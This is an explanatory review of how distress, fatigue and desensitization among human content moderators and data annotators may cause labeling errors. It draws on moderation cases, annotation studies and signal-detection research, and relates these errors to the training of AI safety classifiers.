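# Distress and fatigue as sources of error in labeling harmful content

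## How harmful content is labeled and what counts as an error

Online platforms and AI companies pay people to look at material that may be violent, sexual or hateful and to record whether each item breaks a written policy. Anyone who assigns harm categories in this way is a labeler, including platform moderators, data annotators and crowd workers, who pick up small paid tasks on a website. Their labels help decide what stays online. Companies also use labels of this kind to build safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful content, including the prompts people type into AI systems and the answers they get back. The labels are also used in refusal training, which teaches a model which requests to decline. Some of the work is upsetting, and much of it is long and repetitive. Distress or fatigue very likely affects some labels, but it is much harder to establish how often this happens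 and whether it matters for the models.

### One video, from queue to recorded label

On October 26, 2021, a day after the military coup in Sudan, a Facebook user posted a video of a civilian lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. Voices on the recording said in Arabic that someone had been beaten and left in the street, and the caption told people not to trust the military. The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, handled the post. (The Board is an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.) Meta's software flagged the post as a possible violation the same day, although no user had reported it. A human moderator then judged that the video broke the Violent and Graphic Content policy, which prohibited videos of people in non-medical settings "if they depict dismemberment". Meta removed the post and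 blocked the user from posting for 30 days.

The user objected, and on October 28 the post went to policy and subject matter specialists. A day later Meta decided to allow it as newsworthy, behind a warning screen and for adults only, but an internal miscommunication kept it offline until December 2. Within four days, the record of one clip held a machine's flag, a moderator's decision to remove it and a specialist's decision to allow it. Anyone who builds a training set from such records has to choose which entry to treat as the correct label.

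The Board did not think the moderator had made an error. The moderator applied the rule as written, and the problem was the rule itself. The policy's stated aims left room for graphic posts that raise awareness of abuses, but its rules had no such exception, and neither did the internal standards that moderators worked from. Only specialists could grant a newsworthiness allowance, and they rarely did. Meta counted 17 under this policy in twelve months, against 90.7 million removals in the first three quarters of 2021.

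The same footage might deserve a different label on another platform. Under YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, a clip of road accident victims may be removed when it is shown alone but kept up with an age limit when news coverage explains it. YouTube says its reviewers first look for a violation and, if they find one, check what context the uploader has given and where. Even a careful reader can get stuck here, because the policy requires context for graphic violence to appear in the picture or the sound and rules out relying on a title or description, but a few paragraphs later it accepts a title or description for footage of war zones and civil unrest. It is unclear which rule applies to a clip like the Sudanese one, which has much of its context in the caption.

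### Who labels, under what rules, and who checks

A policy is a set of rules grouped into harm categories, such as graphic violence or hate speech, and most categories are divided further. Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, Meta removes non-medical videos of dismemberment. It allows still photographs of dismemberment, and videos of it from a medical setting, but shows them only to adults and behind a warning screen. An image of an injured patient in pain is also limited to adults but has no warning screen. The labeler therefore has to notice whether the content is a video or a photograph, where the scene takes place and whether it is real or fictional before any question of newsworthiness arises. The gap in the policy that affected the Sudanese video also remains. Meta (2023) considered leaving such videos up with a warning if people shared them to raise awareness, but the recommended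 option was to keep removal as the default, and the current rule on video still has no such exception.

According to the same policy page, Meta has over 15,000 reviewers. That figure may be out of date, because Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) that some moderation teams now have half or two-thirds of their former staff. Contractors in Kenya have also long done part of the work. Research datasets rely more on crowd workers, and in-house experts sometimes check their labels.

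Software now makes most of the routine decisions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU before any person reviewed it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Meta (2026) particularly wants AI to take over repetitive review of graphic material, while people keep the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to law enforcement, and experts train and evaluate the systems. This should spare labelers much of the graphic material. Human labels still matter because somebody has to settle the right answers before a model's accuracy can be measured. Meta's claim that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, quoted by Harrison Dupré, also depends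 on a trusted set of answers.

Checks on the labels come mostly from appeals and audits of samples. In the EU, users can also take a platform's decision to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Platforms there must publish error rates for their automated moderation, but the published data need careful handling. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found problems of consistency and completeness at all of them.

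Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Precision does not account for harmful posts that stayed up. For those, Meta estimates prevalence, meaning how much violating content remains, from samples that reviewers label. In the same quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose on both platforms, largely because Meta had changed its reviewer training and workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and again attributes the apparent increase to how reviewers labeled the samples. Nobody has suggested that strain was involved, but these cases show that a change in how reviewers label content can look like a change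 in how much harmful content there is.

### Errors and honest disagreements

An error is a recorded label that differs from the one that careful application of the policy would give. Together, the errors in a dataset make up its label noise. By this definition, the moderator in the Sudanese case made no error. Meta's software did make one when it removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, since the Oversight Board (2024) held that the removal broke Meta's own policy. However, the Board also records that when Meta looked at the video again, it could not tell for certain whether any internal organs were visible, and it called the post borderline. A labeler who was neither tired nor distressed might well have hesitated over it too.

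The definition also only works if there is a policy to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and differences between their answers are welcome. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply the same rule. Content moderation is prescriptive, and so is most training data for classifiers, or at least it should be, as *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues. That paper also cautions that experts disagree about borderline cases even in criminal law, where definitions are strictest, though many cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

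*Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), shows how far honest answers can differ. They asked 641 American crowd workers to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, and then to fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English without being hostile, and five merely contained swearing. Workers who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who believed that hate speech does real harm rated them as more racist (0.53). The links were far weaker for the posts in African American English, where the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was 0.09. A second study, with 173 workers and 571 posts, gave similar results for the anti-Black posts. In that study, conservative workers also found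 African American English more offensive and more racist.

The study deliberately asked for opinions and imposed no definition, so those low ratings were not errors within it. Someone who saw nothing racist in a post and said so answered truthfully, but the same answer would be a mistake under a policy that names the post's content as hate speech. Clear instructions probably reduce the variation in ratings, but they don't remove it. Sap and colleagues point to datasets with detailed definitions that are still biased against African American English. They also compared their ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the scores tracked the racism ratings of workers high in racist beliefs somewhat better (0.29) than those of other workers (0.17). That difference just missed conventional statistical significance, and they describe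 the comparison as a pilot.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a labeler reviews 200 items in a morning, and someone has already decided the correct label for each. Forty are harmful and 160 are acceptable. The numbers are invented, but the setup is standard.

| | Labeler flags the item | Labeler lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (40 items) | 32 correct flags | 8 misses |
| Acceptable (160 items) | 16 false alarms | 144 correct passes |

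A miss is harmful content labeled as acceptable, and a false alarm is acceptable content labeled as harmful. Two measures from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, can be calculated from the counts of these errors and of the two kinds of correct label. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a labeler distinguishes harmful from acceptable content, regardless of how readily they flag content. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of harm they need before flagging, so a higher value means fewer flags.

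Suppose the same labeler does a similar batch late in the afternoon and makes 13 misses and 8 false alarms. Their sensitivity has hardly changed, but they have become less willing to flag items, so their criterion has risen. Because acceptable items are so much more common, overall accuracy has improved from 88% to 89.5%. Precision has also improved, from 67% to 77%. A manager watching either figure would see an improvement, even though five more harmful items got through. If the labeler had instead made 13 misses and 24 false alarms, sensitivity would have dropped, and any of the usual measures would have shown the decline. A systematic change in sensitivity or criterion between the start and end of a work session is called within-session drift.

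All of this depends on gold items, which have a known, trusted answer and are placed among ordinary work to measure accuracy. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how reliable such answers are. In that study, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work. For the gold labels, an in-house safety expert rated each conversation and a pool of five experts verified the result. The gold label and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts saw a danger that the crowd did not in 30% of all conversations (about 105), and the reverse happened in only 4% (14).

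If the experts are right by definition, the crowd missed a great deal and rarely raised a false alarm, as raters with a high criterion would. There are other explanations. Under a majority vote, a conversation that 45% of raters find unsafe can still be labeled safe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, and presumably know what they meant by them. And many raters may sincerely have seen less harm, since the questions invite personal judgment. For a companion set of 990 conversations, raters were asked whether they "perceive" the chatbot's reply to be unsafe for any reason, according to the wording reproduced in *SimBench* (2025). That sounds more like a request for an opinion than for a ruling. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

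Fatigue may have contributed to those numbers. Raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation, so the full set meant nearly twelve hours of work, and suspicious speed was one of the grounds for discarding raters. But a rater may rush because they are exhausted, bored or never cared about the task, and timing alone can't distinguish these causes. Neither DICES nor the study by Sap and colleagues set out to test the effect of strain, but both show what a study of strain would have to rule out. The most practical safeguard is to compare each labeler's work on comparable gold items early and late in the same day. A person's politics and dialect don't change in those hours, so standing beliefs would be a poor explanation for any change in their labels.

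### Four kinds of strain, and the chain to the models

People often call both distress and fatigue "burnout" or "trauma", which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Distress is emotional strain from the work, ranging from a bad mood after one item to lasting trauma symptoms. Twenty minutes into a first shift, a moderator who opens a video of a child being beaten may be badly distressed but not tired. Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to sustain effort after prolonged work. Reviewing counterfeit handbag listings for seven hours can cause fatigue without distress.

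Desensitization is a weaker emotional or evaluative response to a kind of material after repeated exposure. A well-rested moderator who has reviewed war footage for years may feel very little when watching a shooting but still be shaken by cruelty to animals, because the response has weakened only for material they have seen too often. Secondary traumatic stress is a severe form of distress in which exposure to other people's suffering causes trauma-like symptoms. A former annotator might have nightmares about a project that ended months ago and still label spam accurately in the next job. The two conditions can also occur together, so that someone feels numb while labeling but is frightened at home.

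Which errors should worry a platform depends partly on how its policy is written. Meta's rule on graphic video depends largely on visible facts, and a labeler who no longer feels shock can still see a severed arm. YouTube's policy repeatedly refers to whether a video is intended "to shock or disgust", and a labeler who no longer feels either may not judge that intent as well as before.

Strain becomes a problem for AI safety only if exposure or long work causes it, it changes the labels people give, and the changed labels alter the models trained on them. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the others. A survey can show that moderators suffer, but not whether they label any worse. An experiment in which tired volunteers overlook signals on a screen is only indirect evidence about spotting a threat in a comment thread. Worse labels may also have little effect on the model. Most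 annotation tasks use three to five raters per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and one tired labeler among five will usually be outvoted. If all five have been working since morning and have become less likely to flag content, voting will not correct what they miss. To test the whole sequence directly, researchers would need to measure strain and accuracy in the same people as they label harmful content, then train a model on their labels.

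## How distress, fatigue and desensitization could change a label

To label an item, a person has to look at it, keep the relevant rule in mind, judge whether the item fits the rule and record an answer. Strain could interfere with any of these steps, and psychologists have theories about each. Hardly any of these theories come from content moderation; they grew out of research on radar watching, memory for word lists and reactions to unpleasant pictures. Most of what follows is therefore prediction from other tasks. According to The Conversation (2025), researchers still had little data on whether moderators' working conditions affect their decisions.

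### Running out of attention, or holding it back

One account of fatigue treats attention as a limited supply. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a demanding task uses up mental resources faster than the person can restore them, and lapses of attention follow. On this account, a labeler who has spent five hours telling real injuries from film make-up would notice fewer of the details that separate the two, and so would pass some real injuries and flag some make-up. This drop in sensitivity would come sooner in a harder queue.

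Other theorists think tired people can still do the work but become less willing to. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* outlines a model by the psychologist Robert Hockey, in which people under strain can either protect their performance by trying harder, which is unpleasant, or lower or drop their goals. Robert Kurzban's opportunity-cost model, which *Feeling the force* summarizes, gives a reason for giving up. The feeling of effort signals that the mind could be doing something more rewarding, such as daydreaming, and when the reward is fixed, continuing becomes less worthwhile as the session goes on. That fits a crowd worker fairly well, since the five-hundredth label pays no more than the first.

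A labeler who has stopped trying will tend to give whichever answer takes the least work. In the moderation exercise in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), answering "no" finished the policy question, while "yes" led to another question about which of seven rules the image broke. Moderators from several platforms tended to agree that this resembled their own decisions. If so, labelers who are saving effort will call more content acceptable, and misses should rise while false alarms fall. In a queue where nearly everything breaks the rules, the habitual answer would be "remove", so false alarms would rise and misses would fall.

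*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which followed three annotators through successive batches, gives a hint of such habits. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the later ones, and long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. However, the annotators were labeling sentiment, not harm, and one of the three showed only a weak trend.

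Depletion and withdrawal of effort are hard to tell apart, even when accuracy recovers as soon as someone offers a bonus or feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* raises the possibility that feedback persuades people to devote more of their remaining resources to the task, even while the total shrinks. Hemmerich and colleagues also discuss a proposal that the brain keeps a reserve of stored sugar for short bursts of work. Depletion may therefore be compatible with a brief recovery, but a recovery that lasted for hours without rest would be much harder to explain by depletion.

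According to some theories of boredom, monotonous work requires too little attention, so people drift into their own thoughts. These theories predict that a labeler reviewing handbag listings will do worse than a colleague with a varied and moderately difficult queue, whereas a simple depletion theory would predict the opposite.

### Emotion that competes with the task

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and update the information they need for a task. A labeler applying Meta's rule on graphic video uses it to keep several conditions in mind at once. Schweizer, Satpute and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Affective Information on Working Memory*, review the theory that emotional information competes for this limited capacity, so the capacity used to process it is temporarily unavailable for anything else. According to attentional control theory, an account of how anxiety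 affects thinking, distractions can also be internal, and *Too anxious to control* gives intrusive thoughts and worries as examples.

A labeler who keeps picturing the last video while reading the next comment might forget an exception or skip a condition in the rule. They could then miss harmful content or flag harmless content, depending on which part they overlooked. These errors should be most common when the rules are complicated and in the minutes after the labeler sees something upsetting.

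Gore in the image under review is what the labeler has to assess. Schweizer and colleagues expected emotional material to help when it is part of the task and to hurt when it is a distraction. Across 165 studies, they found negligible to small effects in healthy people. In people with mental health problems, emotional material reduced accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also note that the stock words and pictures used in laboratories mean little to most volunteers, so these studies may understate the effect of a truly upsetting video.

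Labelers with secondary traumatic stress may be more vulnerable. Schweizer and Dalgleish (2011), in *Emotional working memory capacity in posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, asked people to remember neutral words while they read sentences about trauma-related thoughts. People with a history of PTSD did worse than people who had been through trauma without developing it. This memory task is very different from applying a hate speech policy.

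Distressed people can often compensate by putting in more effort. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes attentional control theory, which holds that anxious people can maintain the quality of their work this way but become less efficient. Consistent with this, *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* cites a meta-analysis in which anxiety impaired the efficiency of attentional control but not its effectiveness. A distressed labeler might therefore be slow but still accurate if given enough time, which many labelers don't have. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators typically take roughly 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. The theory therefore predicts that distress will reduce accuracy most where labelers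 cannot control the pace.

### Looking away, and feeling less

People look away from disgusting things. Edgar, Chan and colleagues (*Long-term disgust habituation with limited generalisation in care home workers*, 2024) showed 32 care assistants and a comparison group of 50 other people pairs of pictures, one neutral and one of something like vomit or an open wound, for ten seconds per pair. The screen was blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track where they looked. The comparison group clearly preferred the neutral pictures and avoided the disgusting ones more as the pictures were repeated.

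A labeler who looks away from a wound cannot check whether internal organs are visible, which was the uncertain detail in the Al-Shifa hospital video, so avoidance should lead to misses. But *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* notes that people usually look toward a disgusting picture at first and turn away within two seconds. That may be long enough to see that an image is gory, and a labeler who wants it off the screen might remove it without checking whether the setting is medical, which would be a false alarm. Edgar and colleagues' participants had a more pleasant picture to turn to and no policy question to answer, so their behavior does not show whether misses or false alarms are more likely. The paper on parents adds that sustained looking away is specific to disgust and does not occur with threatening pictures, so avoidance is a poor explanation for missed written threats.

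A desensitized labeler sees the detail but reacts to it less. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron explain that people use their anger to judge how bad something is, so when repeated exposure weakens that anger, their judgments become milder. In their experiment, repetition only slightly lowered ratings of how unethical corporate misdeeds seemed, from 80.9 to 79.4 on a 100-point scale. A labeler affected this way would need more evidence before flagging content, and so would miss more harmful content but raise fewer false alarms.

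Labels for borderline material should change most. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, experimentally induced feelings changed people's ratings of moderate offenses but had no clear effect on their ratings of severe offenses or innocent behavior. A numb moderator would presumably still recognize a beheading but might approve a joke about lynching. Pillai and colleagues explain that the first few exposures to something tend to desensitize people more than later ones. If that holds over a career, moderators' standards would slip mostly early in the job, and comparing those with two and five years' experience would reveal little of the change.

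### Seeing threats that are not there

Distress can also make people more reactive. *Enhancing Agency in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Therapies Through Sensorimotor Technologies* describes hypervigilance, a common symptom of PTSD, as a state of constant alertness to danger in which people may take ambiguous signs for threats. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains that defenses such as anxiety evolved to go off easily because a false alarm usually does little harm, while a missed danger may be fatal. A well-adjusted defense will therefore produce many false alarms. A moderator who once let a real suicide note through might afterwards treat every bleak joke as another one. Their criterion would fall, giving fewer misses and more false alarms, which a platform might even want for suicide threats.

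Whether ordinary distress has this effect seems to depend on the emotion. In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, Baumann and DeSteno (2010) had people in various moods decide quickly whether someone was holding a gun. Anger made people more likely to see guns that weren't there, and Wormwood et al. (2016) describe this bias as stronger in angry participants than in disgusted or sad ones. *Understanding emotion in context* reports that in the week of the Boston Marathon bombings, angry students were quicker to see threats and worse at telling them from harmless things, but that this pattern had changed a month later.

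Fear of an electric shock produced neither pattern. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, sensitivity rose slightly under threat (d′ of 1.66 against 1.55), with no detectable change in the criterion. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, volunteers had to pick out aggressive actions, and the threat of a shock changed neither measure. A brief shock in a laboratory is a weak proxy for months of watching violent video.

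Studies of people with PTSD have also had mixed results. According to *Enhanced Attentional Bias Variability in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, attention was drawn toward threats in some experiments and away from them in others, and at least one experiment showed no bias. The same person may have both tendencies, an idea known as the vigilance–avoidance hypothesis and discussed in *Attention biases in female survivors of chronic interpersonal violence*. A traumatized labeler might then over-flag ambiguous comments and miss details in graphic videos, and a researcher who pooled the labels for both could wrongly conclude that trauma had no effect.

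### Why emotional distance might help

Desensitization may also help labelers see more of what an image shows. The care assistants in Edgar and colleagues' study looked at the disgusting pictures about as much as the neutral ones, including pictures of things they would not meet in a care home. If moderators adapt in the same way, experienced ones should inspect a wound more thoroughly than a newcomer can bear to. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reviews research that describes some desensitization as a useful adaptation among moderators, as long as they keep their normal emotional reactions outside work.

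Experience also brings practice, which can improve detection. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount a 1961 discussion in which a researcher mentioned that people doing a detection task made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. The researcher assumed that their criterion for reporting a signal had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied that a stricter criterion would have reduced both correct and false detections, so the observers had instead become better at telling signals from everything else.

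A clear policy may also protect against numbness. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found that repetition did not make misdeeds seem less wrong when participants were told to judge by reason rather than emotion. A written moderation rule gives labelers a roughly similar instruction. If they apply the rule instead of consulting their feelings, weaker feelings should do little harm and may reduce the false alarms that come with anger.

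This argument is strongest for graphic images judged by visible facts. It is weaker for hate speech, because the care assistants' reduced disgust did not extend to moral or sexual matters. Edgar and colleagues also cannot rule out that squeamish people avoid care work or leave it sooner, which could explain the reduced disgust without any effect of the job itself. And a calm labeler isn't necessarily accurate, since wincing at a cruel joke can prompt someone to read it again.

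### Putting numbers on the predictions

The equal-variance model of signal detection turns these predictions into error rates. It assumes that every item gives the labeler some amount of evidence of harm. For acceptable items, the amounts form a bell curve centered on −d′/2. Harmful items form an identical curve centered on d′/2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The labeler flags anything above the criterion c, which gives:

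hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the labeler flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items they flag. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. Here are the formulas' results for 1,000 invented items, 10% of them harmful.

| Labeler | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
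|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2.0 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 16 | 143 | 84.1% |
| More reluctant to flag | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 31 | 60 | 90.9% |
| Less able to tell | 1.4 | 0 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 24 | 218 | 75.8% |
| Quicker to flag | 2.0 | −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 7 | 278 | 71.6% |

As with the afternoon batch in the earlier example, accuracy rises when the labeler becomes more reluctant to flag, even though misses nearly double. The hypervigilant labeler in the last row catches almost all the harmful items but has the lowest accuracy of the four.

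An accuracy target can therefore reward labelers for letting harmful items through. The Conversation reports that moderators have to be at least 95% accurate. In this example, a labeler with a d′ of 2 is most accurate with a criterion of about 1.1, where they are right 93% of the time but miss 54% of the harmful items. A labeler who passed every item without looking would be right 90% of the time. The fresh labeler's criterion of 0 is best only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

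Inattention can look like a change of judgment. Suppose the fresh labeler stops looking at one item in five and passes it by default. Their hit rate falls to 67.3% and their false-alarm rate to 12.7%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.35. The labeler seems less able to recognize violations and more reluctant to flag them, although their judgment of the items they look at hasn't changed. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion. Very obvious violations offer a way to check, since a labeler who is only reluctant will still catch them, while one who isn't looking will miss some.

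A criterion can also rise without any strain. Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that observers start out expecting too many targets and flag less as they learn how rare targets are. A new moderator in a mostly harmless queue might do the same. Feedback can also shift the criterion. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants who got bad feedback made more false alarms, with no significant change in d′. A manager's comments could therefore change a moderator's labels during a study of fatigue.

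Several mechanisms will often operate at once. People who moderated hate speech for *HateBuffer* (2025) reported more fatigue and more negative emotion afterwards. This is direct evidence that the work causes strain, but not that it leads to worse labels. To find the cause of an error, researchers would have to look at which items are mislabeled, and when.

| Mechanism | Predicted errors | Observation that would count against it |
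|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | More misses and more false alarms, sooner in harder queues | Better pay or feedback restores accuracy for hours without a rest |
| Withdrawal of effort | More of whichever answer takes least work; misses if that answer is "acceptable" | Accuracy falls just as fast when correct labels earn a large bonus |
| Intrusive emotion in working memory | More of both errors, mainly under complicated rules and soon after upsetting items | At a fixed, fast pace, labelers do equally well after upsetting and neutral items |
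| Looking away | More misses that depend on a detail in a disgusting image | Eye tracking shows that labelers looked at the detail they missed |
| Dulled sense of severity | More misses and fewer false alarms on borderline items of a familiar kind | The criterion rises no more for familiar material than for unfamiliar material |
| Heightened alertness to threat | More false alarms and fewer misses on ambiguous items | Hypervigilant labelers flag no more harmless items than their colleagues |
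| Practice and emotional distance | Fewer misses and fewer false alarms | Labelers become calmer with experience, but their sensitivity stays flat or falls |

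## Laboratory experiments on long and stressful judgment tasks

Psychologists have studied long, dull and stressful judgment tasks since the Second World War, but almost never with harmful content. Their volunteers have watched clock hands, searched pictures of luggage for weapons and sorted colored dots, so the results are only indirect evidence about labeling harmful content. In the study most similar to moderation, students approved or rejected research proposals, some of them clearly unethical.

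### Watching a clock for two hours

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why this happened, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory imitation of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white dial one step every second, but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Volunteers had to report the skips, which made up about one movement in a hundred.

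Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute rest after the first half hour restored it fully. As Shalev recounts, a phone call urging people to try harder also improved detection sharply, but telling them to be on high alert whenever an aircraft entered a "danger zone" made no difference.

Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. On many later tasks, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. If labeling follows the same curve, most of the drop in a moderator's accuracy will happen before the first break, and a researcher who compares the second hour of a shift with the seventh may find little difference.

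The usual decline in performance during long monitoring tasks has exceptions. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another, people watched three displays and got worse from the first signal. After several hundred practice trials, some volunteers could do their task automatically, and their performance then held steady for the whole session.

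Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that vigilance tasks lower people's engagement and raise their distress, and that both changes grow with the difficulty of the task. Someone who checks handbag listings all day may therefore end up distressed as well as tired, even though the material is dull. A link between distress and labeling errors would therefore not show that the content caused the distress.

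### Seeing less or reporting less

A drop in detections could come from lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion or both, and researchers have disagreed about this since 1963. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman seemed to have reconciled the two results. In his experiments the criterion became stricter on every kind of task, but d′ fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.71 in standardized units, across many kinds of task.

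Thomson and colleagues later objected that drops like these can be an artifact, because volunteers in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms and a rate near zero has little room to fall. Suppose an observer catches 80% of targets and raises one false alarm among 200 harmless items, which gives a d′ of about 3.42. If the observer can still see just as well but becomes more reluctant to respond, raising the criterion by 0.5, they will catch 63% of targets and most likely raise no false alarms. The formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of zero, so a common correction counts zero as half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then falls to 3.15, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

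To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues had people look for the names of four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in the names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets. When they analyzed only the targets and these lures, the criterion still rose during the session but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument. Klein and Feltmate think it ignores much of the older literature, but they also describe a recent reanalysis of a large study in which an apparent loss of sensitivity was more consistent with lapses of attention.

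A rise in criterion is thus the safest prediction for a labeling session. It is much less certain that labelers also get worse at telling harmful from acceptable content. Gold items could help settle this, but only if they include enough acceptable content that looks harmful, such as a film still of a shooting. If all the acceptable items were obviously harmless, such as holiday photographs, false alarms would be too rare to measure.

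### When violations become rare

Most posts on a platform are harmless, and the rarity of targets alone changes how people judge. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of targets in a simulated baggage search from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on this effect. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no reliable change in d′. This shift is very large but probably an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

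Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when unethical proposals or threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the remaining ones to be unethical or threatening. In the experiment most like moderation, 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board and ruled on 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start. One such proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch. Students who saw a steady mix did not change. In a similar experiment, 48 students judged computer-generated faces. Those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see more of the other faces as threatening, and those who saw a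 steady mix did not.

In a version with blue and purple dots, the widening happened even when students knew that blue dots would become rarer. It also happened when they were told to be consistent, and it shrank but did not disappear when the five most consistent students could win $10 each. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c because, they point out, a question such as whether a face is threatening has no objectively correct answer. Under a fixed written policy, though, the same widening would produce false alarms.

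Feedback explains much of the contradiction over whether people become less or more willing to identify something as a target when targets are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 online workers judge whether dots were blue, while the share of dots from the blue half of the color range fell from 50% to 10%. Workers who were told after every dot whether they had been right became less likely to call a given shade blue, while without this feedback they became more likely to do so. Their ability to tell the colors apart, measured by d′, hardly changed.

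The results probably differ because labelers who get feedback notice different things from those who don't. If half of the 1,000 items in the earlier table had been harmful, the fresh labeler would have made about 80 misses and 80 false alarms, instead of 16 and 143. So when harmful items become rare, a labeler who sees their mistakes will notice that nearly all of them are now false alarms, and will start to flag less. A labeler who gets no feedback notices only that they keep answering "acceptable", may suspect that they have become too lenient, and starts to flag more.

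The evidence for extra misses is stronger than the evidence for widening. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells. When these were rare, feedback made both groups stricter about calling a cell abnormal, though it affected the professionals less. Neither group changed much without feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, which used pictures of skin lesions, the widening without feedback was too weak to be statistically reliable. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites studies in which people widened their categories when judging women's body size but not men's. Widening seems most likely where the standard is vague and people have no other way to know how common the targets are.

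### Which queues resemble which experiment

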